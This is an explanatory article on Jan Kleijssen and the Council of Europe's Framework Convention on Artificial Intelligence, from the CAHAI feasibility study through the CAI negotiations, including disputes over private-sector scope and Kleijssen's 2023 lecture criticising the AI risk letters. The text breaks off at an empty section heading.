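# Jan Kleijssen and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, from CAHAI to the Framework Convention

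## Kleijssen, the Council of Europe and the CAHAI study, to December 2021

Jan Kleijssen is a Dutch lawyer who worked for some forty years at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. According to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Jan Kleijssen* (2025), a conference biography, he ran its department that handled artificial intelligence (AI) until he retired in February 2023. During his last years there, the organisation began work on what became the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

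Two committees carried out that work. From 2019 to 2021 the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. In 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over to negotiate one. CAHAI's study committed no government to anything, so its papers record what the governments' experts favoured before anyone had to sign. In a March 2022 interview, Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, Kleijssen said that governments in a negotiation discuss "every word and every comma", because much of the result will bind them.

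### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states. It had 47 until it expelled Russia in March 2022. People often confuse it with the European Union, a separate organisation with 27 members. The EU can pass regulations that apply in all its member states, including those that voted against them. The Council of Europe has no such power, so it drafts treaties and each state decides whether to join. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.

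A new treaty starts with the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments and gives a committee of experts a mandate to draft the text. Before adopting the text, the Committee of Ministers asks for an opinion from the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. The Assembly can propose amendments but cannot impose them. The Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) wrote the Assembly's report on the AI treaty, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, at this stage. After adoption, the treaty opens for signature. A signature shows only that a government intends to join. A state takes on the obligations by ratifying, usually after a vote in its own parliament, and they become binding once enough states have ratified to bring the treaty into force.

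In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI warned that a convention could stall at ratification. No member state has to ratify a convention, even one it has voted for and signed, and nobody can make a government hurry. Non-member states can generally join too, if the Committee of Ministers invites them and all existing parties agree.

The AI treaty ended up as a framework convention. Conventions and framework conventions are both binding treaties under the same rules of international law. The Council of Europe committee explained that a convention regulates a particular matter concretely, typically by creating rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states a wide choice in how to carry them out. As a result, a person usually cannot rely on a framework convention in court until the state has passed its own legislation. States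 can add detail later through protocols, which are further treaties attached to the main one, but each protocol needs its own ratifications. The Council of Europe had already used a framework convention to protect national minorities.

### Kleijssen's career and his two models

Kleijssen started at the Council of Europe in 1983. His first job was as a lawyer for the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints under the human rights convention. According to the career summary attached to Justice Trends' *Justice and beyond*, an interview of June 2021, he then worked for the Parliamentary Assembly and the Secretary General's private office before moving to the human rights directorate in 2006 as director of standard-setting. In 2011 he became Director of Information Society and Action against Crime, a post in which AI was one of many subjects. Leiden University's *Jan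 Kleijssen*, a profile that reads like his own CV, says he had some 200 staff working on subjects ranging from data protection and cybercrime to prisons and money laundering.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a lecture given after he had left the Council of Europe, Kleijssen (2023) said that he had "pushed hard" for the organisation to take up AI governance. Other documents are consistent with his account. According to the Leiden University profile, the Secretary General chose him in 2018 to lead work on proposals for the organisation's future, and ministers drew on those proposals at a meeting in Helsinki in May 2019. An undated statement from about that time on Kleijssen's official web page announced that the Secretary General would propose AI regulation as one of the major challenges in a strategic agenda running to 2028. Kleijssen was therefore well placed to influence the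 agenda, but these sources don't show how much the outcome owed to him. A notice for a talk by Kleijssen (2025) states only that the Council "gradually began to address AI governance".

He had two treaties in mind as models, both from his own department's field. Convention 108, of 1981, was the first international treaty on data protection, and he liked to call it a forerunner of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, of 2001, obliges states to criminalise offences such as computer fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. To explain why a regional body should write rules for a global technology, he told Justice Trends that 65 countries, many of them outside Europe, had ratified the Budapest Convention, and that the Council of Europe had worked on it in more than 130 countries the year before.

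The Budapest Convention is the stronger of the two precedents. CAHAI counted 66 parties to it and 55 to Convention 108 at the end of 2021, when the Council of Europe had 47 members. At least 19 parties to the Budapest Convention were therefore non-members, after twenty years. All 47 members had joined Convention 108, so only eight of its parties were non-members after forty years, which shows that a treaty open to the world can stay mostly European for a long time.

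Kleijssen also cited cloning as proof that the Council of Europe could move fast. In *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, published on his official page, he recalled that scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and that the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine opened for signature in 1997, and he credited the convention with prohibiting human cloning. The ban came in a protocol to the convention, as he told Justice Trends more precisely in 2021. That version is more useful for AI because it shows a general treaty gaining a specific prohibition later.

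### Why ethics codes were not enough for him

By 2019 companies, governments and international organisations had produced many ethical charters for AI. Kleijssen did not dismiss them, but throughout these years he objected that nobody could enforce them. The official page already contains the main point, that "we clearly need regulation to leave essential decision-making to humans". There he named discrimination, loss of privacy, security or dignity, restrictions on free expression and the manipulation of opinion as risks that called for legal limits. In December 2019 the German news site Heise published a piece under a headline that translates roughly as "Ethics for AI is good, laws to regulate AI are better?" His Leiden University profile lists it among his interviews.

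Kleijssen explained more of his reasoning in the June 2021 interview with Justice Trends. He said that an algorithm that picks songs on Spotify hardly affects anyone's rights, but one that decides a job application or a court case does. By his account, a recruitment system at Amazon learned that women were unfit for senior posts because the company had no senior women. He also cited American systems that used data on past detainees and biased bail decisions against Black suspects. From these examples he argued that people and machines should be treated equally. If the law requires long training for judges, it should require comparable standards for any system that takes over their decisions, and for the people who build it. He also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an algorithm, and clear rules for the design, development and use of these systems.

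By March 2022 his main example came from the Netherlands, his home country. The Dutch tax authorities had used an automated system to look for fraud among families receiving childcare and other benefits. It wrongly flagged thousands of them and was biased against people with foreign names. Kleijssen told Tech For Good about a single mother on €1,000 a month who had to repay €100,000 within six months, and said that the authorities had taken more than 1,000 children into care. The system "had not been tested", he said, and had no human oversight. The tax authorities may have had an ethical standard, he argued, but it would have made no difference, because "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard".

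This is a good argument against relying on charters alone, but less clearly one for a new treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights already bound the Netherlands at the time, yet according to the magazine, Dutch courts turned the families away because they assumed an automatic system could not make mistakes. Kleijssen granted in 2021 that existing law partly covered many of the concerns. He needed to show that specific duties, such as testing and human oversight, would have caught problems that general rights did not, and the Dutch case gives that some support. The argument also fits awkwardly with the instrument governments eventually chose, a framework convention. Such a convention places obligations on governments, which he complained ethics codes fail to do, but it does not by itself give the single mother anything to invoke in court.

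He also reported resistance. In the same interview, he said that most member states had no settled position on AI and that ministries within one country disagreed, with justice ministries leaning towards common rules and some economics ministries fearing they would lose ground to the United States and China. The magazine replied that medicine and finance have flourished in Europe under tight regulation. In June 2021 he hoped for a treaty within two and a half years, and *Jan Kleijssen* (2022), a talk posted by I4ADA, an institute for digital accountability, gave 2023 as the expected year. The Committee of Ministers did not adopt the text until May 2024.

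### CAHAI and its feasibility study

The Committee of Ministers created CAHAI on 11 September 2019 and gave it two years to find out, after broad consultation, whether a legal framework covering AI systems from design to use was feasible and what it might contain. The framework was to be based on the Council of Europe's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had no authority to negotiate. Kleijssen's directorate supplied the secretariat, so he was responsible for organising and managing the committee's work, but the governments held the votes.

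According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, all 47 member states at the time sent representatives, and Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired the committee. Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States took part as observers, as did bodies such as the EU, UNESCO and the OECD. Technology companies, civil society groups and universities also had seats. The companies joined through a partnership scheme that, according to his profile, Kleijssen had started.

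Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, was one of the opening speakers at the first meeting in November 2019. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, and Kleijssen joined its advisory board after he retired. The speech, as published in ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe*, begins by thanking Kleijssen for the invitation. Muller asked the delegates to consider whether we want to use a technology at all, even if it works flawlessly and without bias, which the speech called "Question Zero". Muller also wrote a study for the committee on AI's impact on human rights, which ALLAI's *The Council of Europe report* described as a basis for a possible binding instrument.

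In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly, working from seven committee reports, called on the Committee of Ministers to support a legally binding instrument on AI, "possibly in the form of a convention". Ævarsdóttir recounts that its members wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address all stakeholders, include means of enforcement and be open to states outside the Council of Europe. They considered self-regulation by private actors inadequate and thought the concentration of data and power in a few large firms called for democratic oversight.

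Two months later, CAHAI adopted its study at an online meeting with more than 200 participants, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). CAHAI's members had found that no international legal instrument dealt specifically with AI and that existing ones left gaps. Their comparison of ways to fill those gaps is the most interesting part of the study.

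One option was to add a protocol on AI to the European Convention on Human Rights. This would have been the strongest statement of principle, but a poor place for detailed requirements, and it would have sent technical disputes to a court that already had too many cases. Another was to extend Convention 108, whose national data protection authorities could have taken on AI as well. But that convention concerns personal data, and AI can do harm without processing any. States had also only finished modernising the convention in 2018. Recommendations and codes of conduct would be quick and flexible, but the Council of Europe committee, like Kleijssen, thought them insufficient on their own because they lack effective enforcement.

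That left a new treaty, and the members were cautious because rules that were too rigid might deter states from signing or, if they did sign, hold back useful research. CAHAI concluded that a suitable framework would combine binding and non-binding instruments, with "a convention or framework convention" of general principles at the centre and more specific rules for particular sectors. It did not choose between the two forms. It also did not settle on a definition of AI, though it wanted one that did not depend on any particular technique. It recorded differing views on whether AI needed its own rules on liability for damage, and listed points to consider if the Committee of Ministers took up the question. These included that people harmed by AI should have the same protection as people harmed by older technologies, and that the rules should take account of cases that cross borders. Kleijssen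 said afterwards that the member states had approved the study unanimously.

### The final paper, December 2021

CAHAI held a public consultation in the spring of 2021. During the year, one working group drafted elements for a treaty and another drafted elements for the instruments that might accompany it. The Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting* (2021) reports that the committee adopted the result at that meeting, held from 30 November to 2 December, for submission to the Committee of Ministers.

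This paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), went further than the study. CAHAI changed "may" to "should" and recommended a "legally binding transversal instrument", one that applies across all sectors. It would cover the development, design and application of AI "irrespective of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The committee repeated the point about private actors in several places, so the wording was deliberate. It also wanted non-member states that shared the same standards to be able to join, which would widen the instrument's effect and give industry the same rules across borders.

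Obligations would grow with risk. States would sort AI systems into classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and the treaty would allow a ban or moratorium on the last. The committee suggested paying particular attention to biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, especially where they lead to mass surveillance, and to social scoring that decides who gets essential services. A ban would be allowed only if the risk was objectively established and no other measure would be equally effective, and states should be able to lift it if the risk fell. Muller's question about flawless technology has no real place in that test, which depends on risk and not on whether anyone wants the technology.

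The Council of Europe committee proposed that people should have a right to know that an AI system is involved in a decision about them, a right to an effective remedy and a right to deal with a human being. Public authorities would have to provide human review of decisions made or informed by AI, unless there were overriding grounds not to. Whistleblowers would be protected, and states would consider setting up independent supervisory authorities. The treaty would come with a detailed, non-binding method, known by the acronym HUDERIA, for assessing a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

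CAHAI leaned towards framing these rights as a mixture of direct rights for individuals and duties on states, but only "where feasible and necessary". The phrase "legally binding transversal instrument" could describe either a convention or a framework convention, so the choice between them was still open, as it had been in 2020. Civil liability was also unsettled, and the committee thought it worth examining whether states needed a common approach.

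The largest gap concerned security. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, so military AI was outside its scope from the beginning. But much AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes, and intelligence and security services are distinct from defence. CAHAI left for further consideration whether a treaty could cover dual-use AI or these services, "taking into account possible difficulties in this respect".

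## The new committee in 2022, its mandate and its observer states

According to the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), CAHAI's mandate to study a possible treaty ran until 31 December 2021. The CAI's mandate began the next day. The new committee had to "establish an international negotiation process" and produce a legal text, so its delegates would be debating wording that might later bind their own governments.

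### The terms of reference

The ministers used the CAI's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), to ask for an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023. The committee's term ran until the end of 2024, though the ministers had approved the last year only provisionally, pending the next budget.

The word "appropriate" left much undecided. The terms describe a legal framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument for AI in general, together with binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. So the ministers allowed a treaty without yet requiring one. They may have been cautious because they set these terms before discussing CAHAI's final paper, which recommended a binding instrument. The Council of Europe put that paper on the agenda of the ministers' deputies (the ambassadors who act for them between sessions)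 for 16 February 2022.

Each member state had one vote in the CAI. The EU, other international organisations, non-member states, companies and civil society groups could send representatives but not vote. Russia ceased to be a member on 16 March 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine and less than three weeks before the CAI first met, leaving 46 votes. As a member, Russia had been entitled to a seat in CAHAI, but it had no part in negotiating the treaty.

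The budget was small for a treaty intended to have global reach. The Council of Europe set aside about €174,000 for the CAI's meetings in 2022 and €222,000 in 2023, mostly for travel, interpretation and translation, plus one and a half staff posts.

### From Rome to the decision of 30 June

The CAI first met in Rome and online from 4 to 6 April 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) for that meeting, the committee elected Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of the Swiss communications office, as chair for one year, renewable once. Gregor Strojin, who had chaired CAHAI, became vice-chair. Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, which became important within a few months.

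Bjørn Berge, the Deputy Secretary General, opened the committee's first meeting. In the Council of Europe's *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the aim was "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible", and that he believed the member states wanted this.

The delegates then settled the question the ministers had left open by recommending unanimously that the "appropriate legal instrument" be legally binding and open to interested non-member states. They asked Schneider to write a draft before the next meeting.

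The ministers took up the recommendation in Turin on 20 May. Four days later Kleijssen briefed the CAI's bureau, the small group that steers the committee between meetings. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022), he explained that the ministers had welcomed the recommendation and told their deputies to move quickly, but that discussions about the nature of the instrument were continuing. Because of the Turin decision, the secretariat could not send out the draft until the end of June.

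On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers instructed the CAI to draw up a binding treaty quickly. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) quotes the decision at length. The ministers had not yet chosen between a "convention" and a "framework convention", but they had decided that the treaty would be open to non-member states.

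The mandate was now firmer about the instrument's form and arguably more modest about its content. Under the original terms, a binding instrument would include general common principles. In June the ministers wanted an instrument "focused on" them. They did not call it a "Draft Framework Convention" or move the deadline to 30 April 2024 until the next terms, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023).

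### The draft of September 2022

Schneider and the secretariat called their text the "zero draft", a basis for discussion that came before any official first draft. The CAI went through most of it in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* noted at the time that the text was not public, but the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the minutes of the meeting, describes it in some detail.

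It kept most of CAHAI's ideas, including human review of decisions and the right to be told when an AI system made or substantially informed one. People would also have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Authorities or companies would have to keep records of a system's use, and people could ask to see them. The minutes mention no separate right to deal with a human being, which CAHAI had proposed. National law would decide how people exercised these rights.

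The draft also named some practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring, and allowed a moratorium or ban on other systems with unacceptable risks. It included a principle of legal liability for unlawful harm, although CAHAI had not reached a common position on liability. HUDERIA, the method for assessing a system's impact, was still an outline, and the secretariat had not decided whether it would be part of the treaty or a separate, non-binding document.

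Two features of the zero draft's scope became important later. It applied to private as well as public providers and users of AI. It also excluded national defence but not national security, so it still covered intelligence and security services. Civil society groups had asked for this on the day the CAI first met. In *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented international NGOs in the committee, called for the treaty to cover national security and civilian uses of dual-use systems.

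### The EU asks for a mandate

The EU's member states held 27 of the CAI's 46 votes, but they had no official position on any of this in September. Under EU law, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules. The European Commission had proposed such rules in the AI Act in April 2021, and it saw a "very significant overlap" between the Act and the zero draft. On 18 August 2022 it therefore asked the EU's member governments for authority to negotiate on the Union's behalf.

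The Commission wanted the treaty to be fully consistent with EU law, to be open to the EU itself, and to include a "disconnection clause", under which EU states that joined would apply EU law in their dealings with one another. The clause would protect the AI Act, which was still going through the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, from a second set of rules. It would also make the treaty change least among EU states, the largest bloc of its likely members.

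The governments were not willing to let the Commission negotiate on everything. In October the Czech presidency circulated a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which limited the Commission to matters that belong exclusively to the EU. The draft came in two versions, which differed on national security. One left security to each member state and did not require the Commission to exclude it from the treaty. Under the other, the Commission had to match the treaty's scope to that of the AI Act, which would have excluded national security altogether. CAHAI had left the question of the security services unanswered, and it was now part of a dispute over who should represent Europe in the negotiations.

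In Strasbourg, meanwhile, the EU delegation said that until the mandate was settled, neither the Commission nor any EU state could take official positions on the draft, and they could only ask questions. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports that eight organisations expressed disappointment in a joint statement after the meeting. The CAI had planned to meet again from 23 to 25 November, but in September it set its next meeting for January 2023. The minutes give no reason, but the committee may well have been waiting for the EU. By January the Commission's representatives "contributed actively to the negotiations", according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that was an observer in the CAI.

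### The observer states

Non-member states were free to speak while the EU waited. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States are observers at the Council of Europe, and the Committee of Ministers named them as participants in the CAI's first terms of reference. Israel does not have that status, so the ministers listed it separately as an observer to the committee. All six had attended CAHAI and were in Rome.

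The other observer states joined later. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the September 2022 meeting, still counted six. By the terms the ministers set in 2023 for the following two years, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined Israel on the list. Australia was not yet on it, but the Treaty Office of the Council of Europe (2025) counts Australia among the eleven non-member states that took part in drawing up the treaty. That suggests Australia joined late in the negotiations, since the last meeting before adoption was in March 2024.

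The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* web page gives a final list of fourteen observer states, which adds Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana. None of these three helped to negotiate the text. According to the Council of Europe's *Ghana Becomes Second African State to Join CAI as an Observer* (2025), the Committee of Ministers, which decides on such requests, approved Ghana's on 30 April 2025, almost a year after it had adopted the treaty.

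| Non-member states | Entry into the CAI | In CAHAI | Negotiated the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Holy See, Japan, Mexico, United States | From the start, as standing observers at the Council of Europe | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | From the start, as an observer to the committee | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay | Between the September 2022 meeting and the 2023 terms | No | Yes |
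| Australia | Probably after the 2023 terms | No | Yes |
| Cameroon | Before 30 April 2025 | No | No |
| Ecuador | Date not published on the committee's page | No | No |
| Ghana | 30 April 2025 | No | No |

Formally, both kinds of observer had the same rights. They could send people at their own expense but could not vote. In September, however, the CAI set up a drafting group to prepare the treaty and limited it to "potential Parties". Since the ministers had opened the treaty to non-members, this included states such as the United States and Japan but excluded companies and NGOs. Meta had registered five people for that meeting and ALLAI four, including Catelijne Muller, but neither qualified for the drafting group. ECNL had asked in April for the CAI to keep CAHAI's openness to civil society. NGOs could still speak in the full committee, to which the drafting group reported.

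Some of the observers clearly took the work seriously. The United States had two people on the participant list in Rome and eight on the September list, which is in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). Four of the eight came from the Justice Department and one from the Defense Department, even though national defence was outside the treaty. Japan went from one person to seven. Germany, which had a vote, had one person on each list.

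### What wider participation cost

The precedent for including these states was the Budapest Convention, which countries well beyond Europe had joined. A treaty with only European members would also do little about AI systems built in the United States, and it would largely repeat the AI Act for the 27 EU states.

Including the observer states meant giving them influence over the text. They had no vote, but they could refuse to join, and the more the Council of Europe wanted a global treaty, the more a refusal would matter. The member states are all bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and subject to its court in Strasbourg, while the United States, Japan and the other observers are not. In September several delegations, "particularly from non-European States", wanted to agree on the overall direction before going through the draft in detail. They said the treaty should express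 a common understanding of principles that included their perspective, not only a European one.

Other delegations, unnamed in the Council of Europe minutes, wanted to avoid burdening innovation, to be cautious about making individual provisions binding, and to consider focusing on public authorities. These views may not have been only American. The United States later led the push to limit the treaty's reach over private companies, but European governments had similar worries. Berge had said in Rome that the instrument must not stifle innovation, and Kleijssen had described economics ministries that feared falling behind.

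A change in the terms of reference is consistent with the observers having had some effect. In 2021 the ministers wanted a framework based on the Council of Europe's standards. In the 2023 version they added "other relevant international standards", which would be easier to accept for states that have never accepted the European ones. But the Council of Europe gave no reason for the addition, and EU governments might also have welcomed it.

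### Kleijssen during 2022

Kleijssen favoured wide participation. In his March interview with Tech For Good, before the CAI had met, he said he hoped the observer states "will actively continue to participate". He also said governments had allowed less than two years to negotiate "what would be the world's first AI treaty". He was right about the deadline, but he spoke of a treaty before the ministers had ordered a binding instrument, which they did at the end of June.

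His fullest recorded statement was a short speech in September, after Schneider had opened the meeting. He told the delegates that they had a rare "window of opportunity" to set standards with global reach, and warned that states which respect neither democracy nor human rights might otherwise set the benchmarks. He said the Council of Europe was uniquely placed to do this because its members negotiate as equals and it has long brought in non-members, and he again cited the Budapest Convention as proof. The minutes do not record him discussing what the zero draft should contain, private companies, or what the Council of Europe should be willing to give up to keep the United States involved.

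The rest of the public record is thin. He made closing remarks in Rome, but the list of decisions does not record what he said. I4ADA posted his talk on the treaty in June. The Leiden University profile lists a 1 July interview with the Swedish data protection forum Forum för Dataskydd, with a headline about the Council of Europe preparing an international convention on AI. The Council of Europe's *Jan Kleijssen Director*, an official list of his speeches and articles, has no entries for 2022. A director of his rank would have done much of his work in private conversations and through his staff, and the CAI's secretariat, which helped Schneider write the zero draft, included the head of the Information Society department. But the documents from 2022 show Kleijssen as an advocate and a go-between, and credit the draft to the chair and the secretariat.

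## The negotiations from January 2023 to March 2024

The CAI met again in Strasbourg from 11 to 13 January 2023, with the EU now free to negotiate. Before debating the text, the delegates had to deal with a complaint about who was allowed to draft it.

### The closed drafting group

Some of the observers excluded from the drafting group asked the committee to reconsider. According to the ICC, the United States had proposed the restriction in September with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, and the minutes recorded it as a decision although the committee had never formally approved it. In its report of the January meeting, the Council of Europe (2023) maintained that the committee had decided the matter. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the secretariat.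 Kleijssen was still the director, but none of these accounts mentions him.

The Americans may have started the closed group in September, but the governments confirmed it in January 2023. Slovenia and Austria spoke in favour of outside expertise. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed. The Europeans could have ended the arrangement at that point but did not.

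Under the new working method, the drafting group would write a few sections at a time and send them to the observers, who could comment in writing and then speak in the full committee. Schneider, the chair, gave his reasons for the method in February, after someone had leaked documents and delegations' positions. According to the Council of Europe's record, he said negotiators must be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". The secretariat raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential", but the committee agreed to publish the revised draft.

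This secrecy was normal for the Council of Europe. The Committee of Ministers refused in 1965 to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University (Stoyanova, 2025). The secretariat refused Stoyanova's 2025 request for the AI treaty's papers. Most of what outsiders know about each government's position therefore comes from leaks to journalists.

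Civil society groups objected to the closed doors, pointing out that CAHAI had managed without them. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes blamed the example of the Budapest Convention, a treaty about police cooperation, and noted that NGOs had helped to modernise Convention 108. The two conventions, Kleijssen's favourite models, thus set opposite precedents for involving NGOs. The three writers also complained that many delegates now came from economics ministries, because the same officials were handling the EU's AI Act.

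The chance to comment became less useful as the year went on. In June the committee told the secretariat to organise informal drafting meetings until December to resolve the hardest issues, and the full committee did not meet again until late October.

### Kleijssen moves to ALLAI

Kleijssen made opening remarks at the January meeting, shortly before he retired. In the Council of Europe's list of decisions, the committee thanked him for his "key role in the Organisation taking up this important work". Such thanks are usually generous, but the wording is fairly specific in crediting him with getting AI onto the agenda, and it doesn't mention the treaty's text.

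On 16 February ALLAI (2023) announced that Kleijssen had joined its advisory board and called him "the driving force behind the AI-treaty". This is a stronger claim, made by an organisation introducing its new adviser. ALLAI was an observer in the CAI, so Kleijssen could stay involved without speaking for the Council of Europe, but he no longer had access to the drafting group.

In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), ALLAI had already welcomed the draft's "wide scope" and proposed that AI providers and users should owe a special duty of care to the people their systems affect. Japan, in the same document, called the scope "unclear and too broad".

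### Should the treaty bind companies?

Only states and the EU could join the treaty. Negotiators disagreed over whether a state that joined would have to apply the treaty's rules to private companies, or only to public bodies such as its tax office, courts and police.

The United States wanted the narrower version. In June 2023 Euractiv reported, in *EU’s AI ambitions at risk*, that the UK, Canada and Israel supported it, and that the Americans had just presented a refined proposal in Strasbourg. The treaty would cover AI used by a state or on its behalf, and each state could declare at any time how far it would go beyond that. Under this "opt-in", a government that did nothing would have no duties concerning companies. Euractiv noted that states usually declare what they want to leave out of a treaty, and that an opt-in would spare governments the embarrassment of doing so. It also reported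 that the secretariat had indulged the idea to encourage wide participation. One anonymous source added that the Council of Europe hoped for American money to promote the treaty, as it had received for the Budapest Convention.

The American government did not publicly explain its position in any detail during the talks, but American industry explained its own. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), three trade associations told Secretary of State Antony Blinken that Congress and the state legislatures were still debating hundreds of AI bills, and that a treaty would pre-empt them. They feared the treaty would conflict with the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House, such as outside testing of new systems. They also expected Europeans to use the treaty against American firms, and noted that five of the six companies facing the strictest rules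 under the EU's Digital Markets Act were American.

The point about timing is reasonable, but the claim that the treaty would hand "the regulatory reins to a European body" is not, because a framework convention leaves so much to each state. Seven members of Congress also disagreed with the associations. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023), they asked Blinken to support a treaty that covered both the public and private sectors and to let civil society back in. They quoted the administration's own view that voluntary commitments were "only a first step". Microsoft had told the CAI in 2022 that it welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between public and private sector requirements.

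The European Commission opposed the opt-in. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, it thought that exempting companies would weaken human rights protection and conflict with international law. It also had little to lose from a broad treaty, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway, and such a treaty might bring other countries closer to its rules. However, it wanted to exclude AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, as the AI Act did, and it was reluctant to go beyond the Act except to protect whistleblowers.

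Civil society groups therefore agreed with the Commission about companies but with neither side about security. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) opposed any blanket exemptions. Hickok and Shattuck's *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the dangers were clearest in the private sector and pointed to healthcare, hiring, credit and insurance. In many countries, private firms make decisions in these areas that can affect a person as much as anything a ministry does.

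### Kleijssen's lecture of June 2023

In the Hans Franken Lecture at Leiden University on 30 June 2023, a few weeks after the American proposal, Kleijssen also argued that the treaty should cover private companies. He spoke as an adviser to ALLAI and said that confidentiality prevented him from discussing the draft. But the debate over scope was already public, and he called it "essential" that governments uphold the treaty's minimum safeguards for all uses of AI. Exempting companies, he said, would be like insisting that state nuclear facilities follow safety regulations "but that private ones do not".

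The comparison counters the idea that a system is less dangerous because a company owns it. It doesn't fully address the American position that each country should decide for itself how to regulate its companies, since a government could regulate private reactors strictly without a treaty. Kleijssen also needed to argue that governments would fail to do this for AI unless a treaty obliged them. He came closest when he complained that so few states had a comprehensive AI strategy.

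His main example of present harm was again the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He now said that the authorities had accused up to 35,000 people of fraud, 94 percent of them wrongly, and had taken some 3,000 children from their parents. In 2022 he had put the number of children at more than 1,000. He added that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, had found that algorithms made the discrimination systematic. The tax authority is a public body, so even the American version of the treaty would have covered this case. Two of his shorter examples were more relevant to the dispute because they involved private companies: a chatbot that had recommended suicide to a young Belgian, who then killed himself, and the Italian data protection authority's challenge to OpenAI over ChatGPT.

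He then turned to the open letters on AI risk that had appeared that spring. He said people should not lose sleep over those dangers, "at least not yet". He called the letters "disingenuous" and was convinced that they deliberately fed hype around the leading companies' products. He argued that a six-month pause would be hard to verify and would favour those companies over smaller ones. He wanted them to deal with the risks that already existed.

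Kleijssen described letters signed by people "including Elon Musk and Sam Altman" that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear holocaust and proposed a halt to research. His description combines two documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling for a pause, which Musk signed but Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement does not mention a pause, and of the two men only Altman signed it.

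The mix-up matters because his objections apply to different texts. The suspicion of hype is somewhat plausible for the May statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and for Musk, who was setting up his own AI company when he called for others to pause. But it doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher with no AI product to sell, signed both texts, or why Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks and then signed the statement.

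The argument about smaller companies applies only to the March letter, and even there it looks weak. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Smaller firms were well behind that and could have used the six months to catch up. Kleijssen's point about verification was stronger, since the signatories wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. They did explain that laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, and that governments would step in if the laboratories refused to stop.

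Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, responded at the time to this kind of criticism about present harms. He said that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias and misinformation among those that needed attention. The main disagreement is over how much warning there will be. In saying "not yet", Kleijssen assumes that people will have time to act once the larger danger is plain. Yet in the same lecture he praised European policymakers for starting on a treaty years before the letters, because such work is slow. The letter-writers could make much the same argument for starting early on the risk of extinction.

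### From the public draft to the deal

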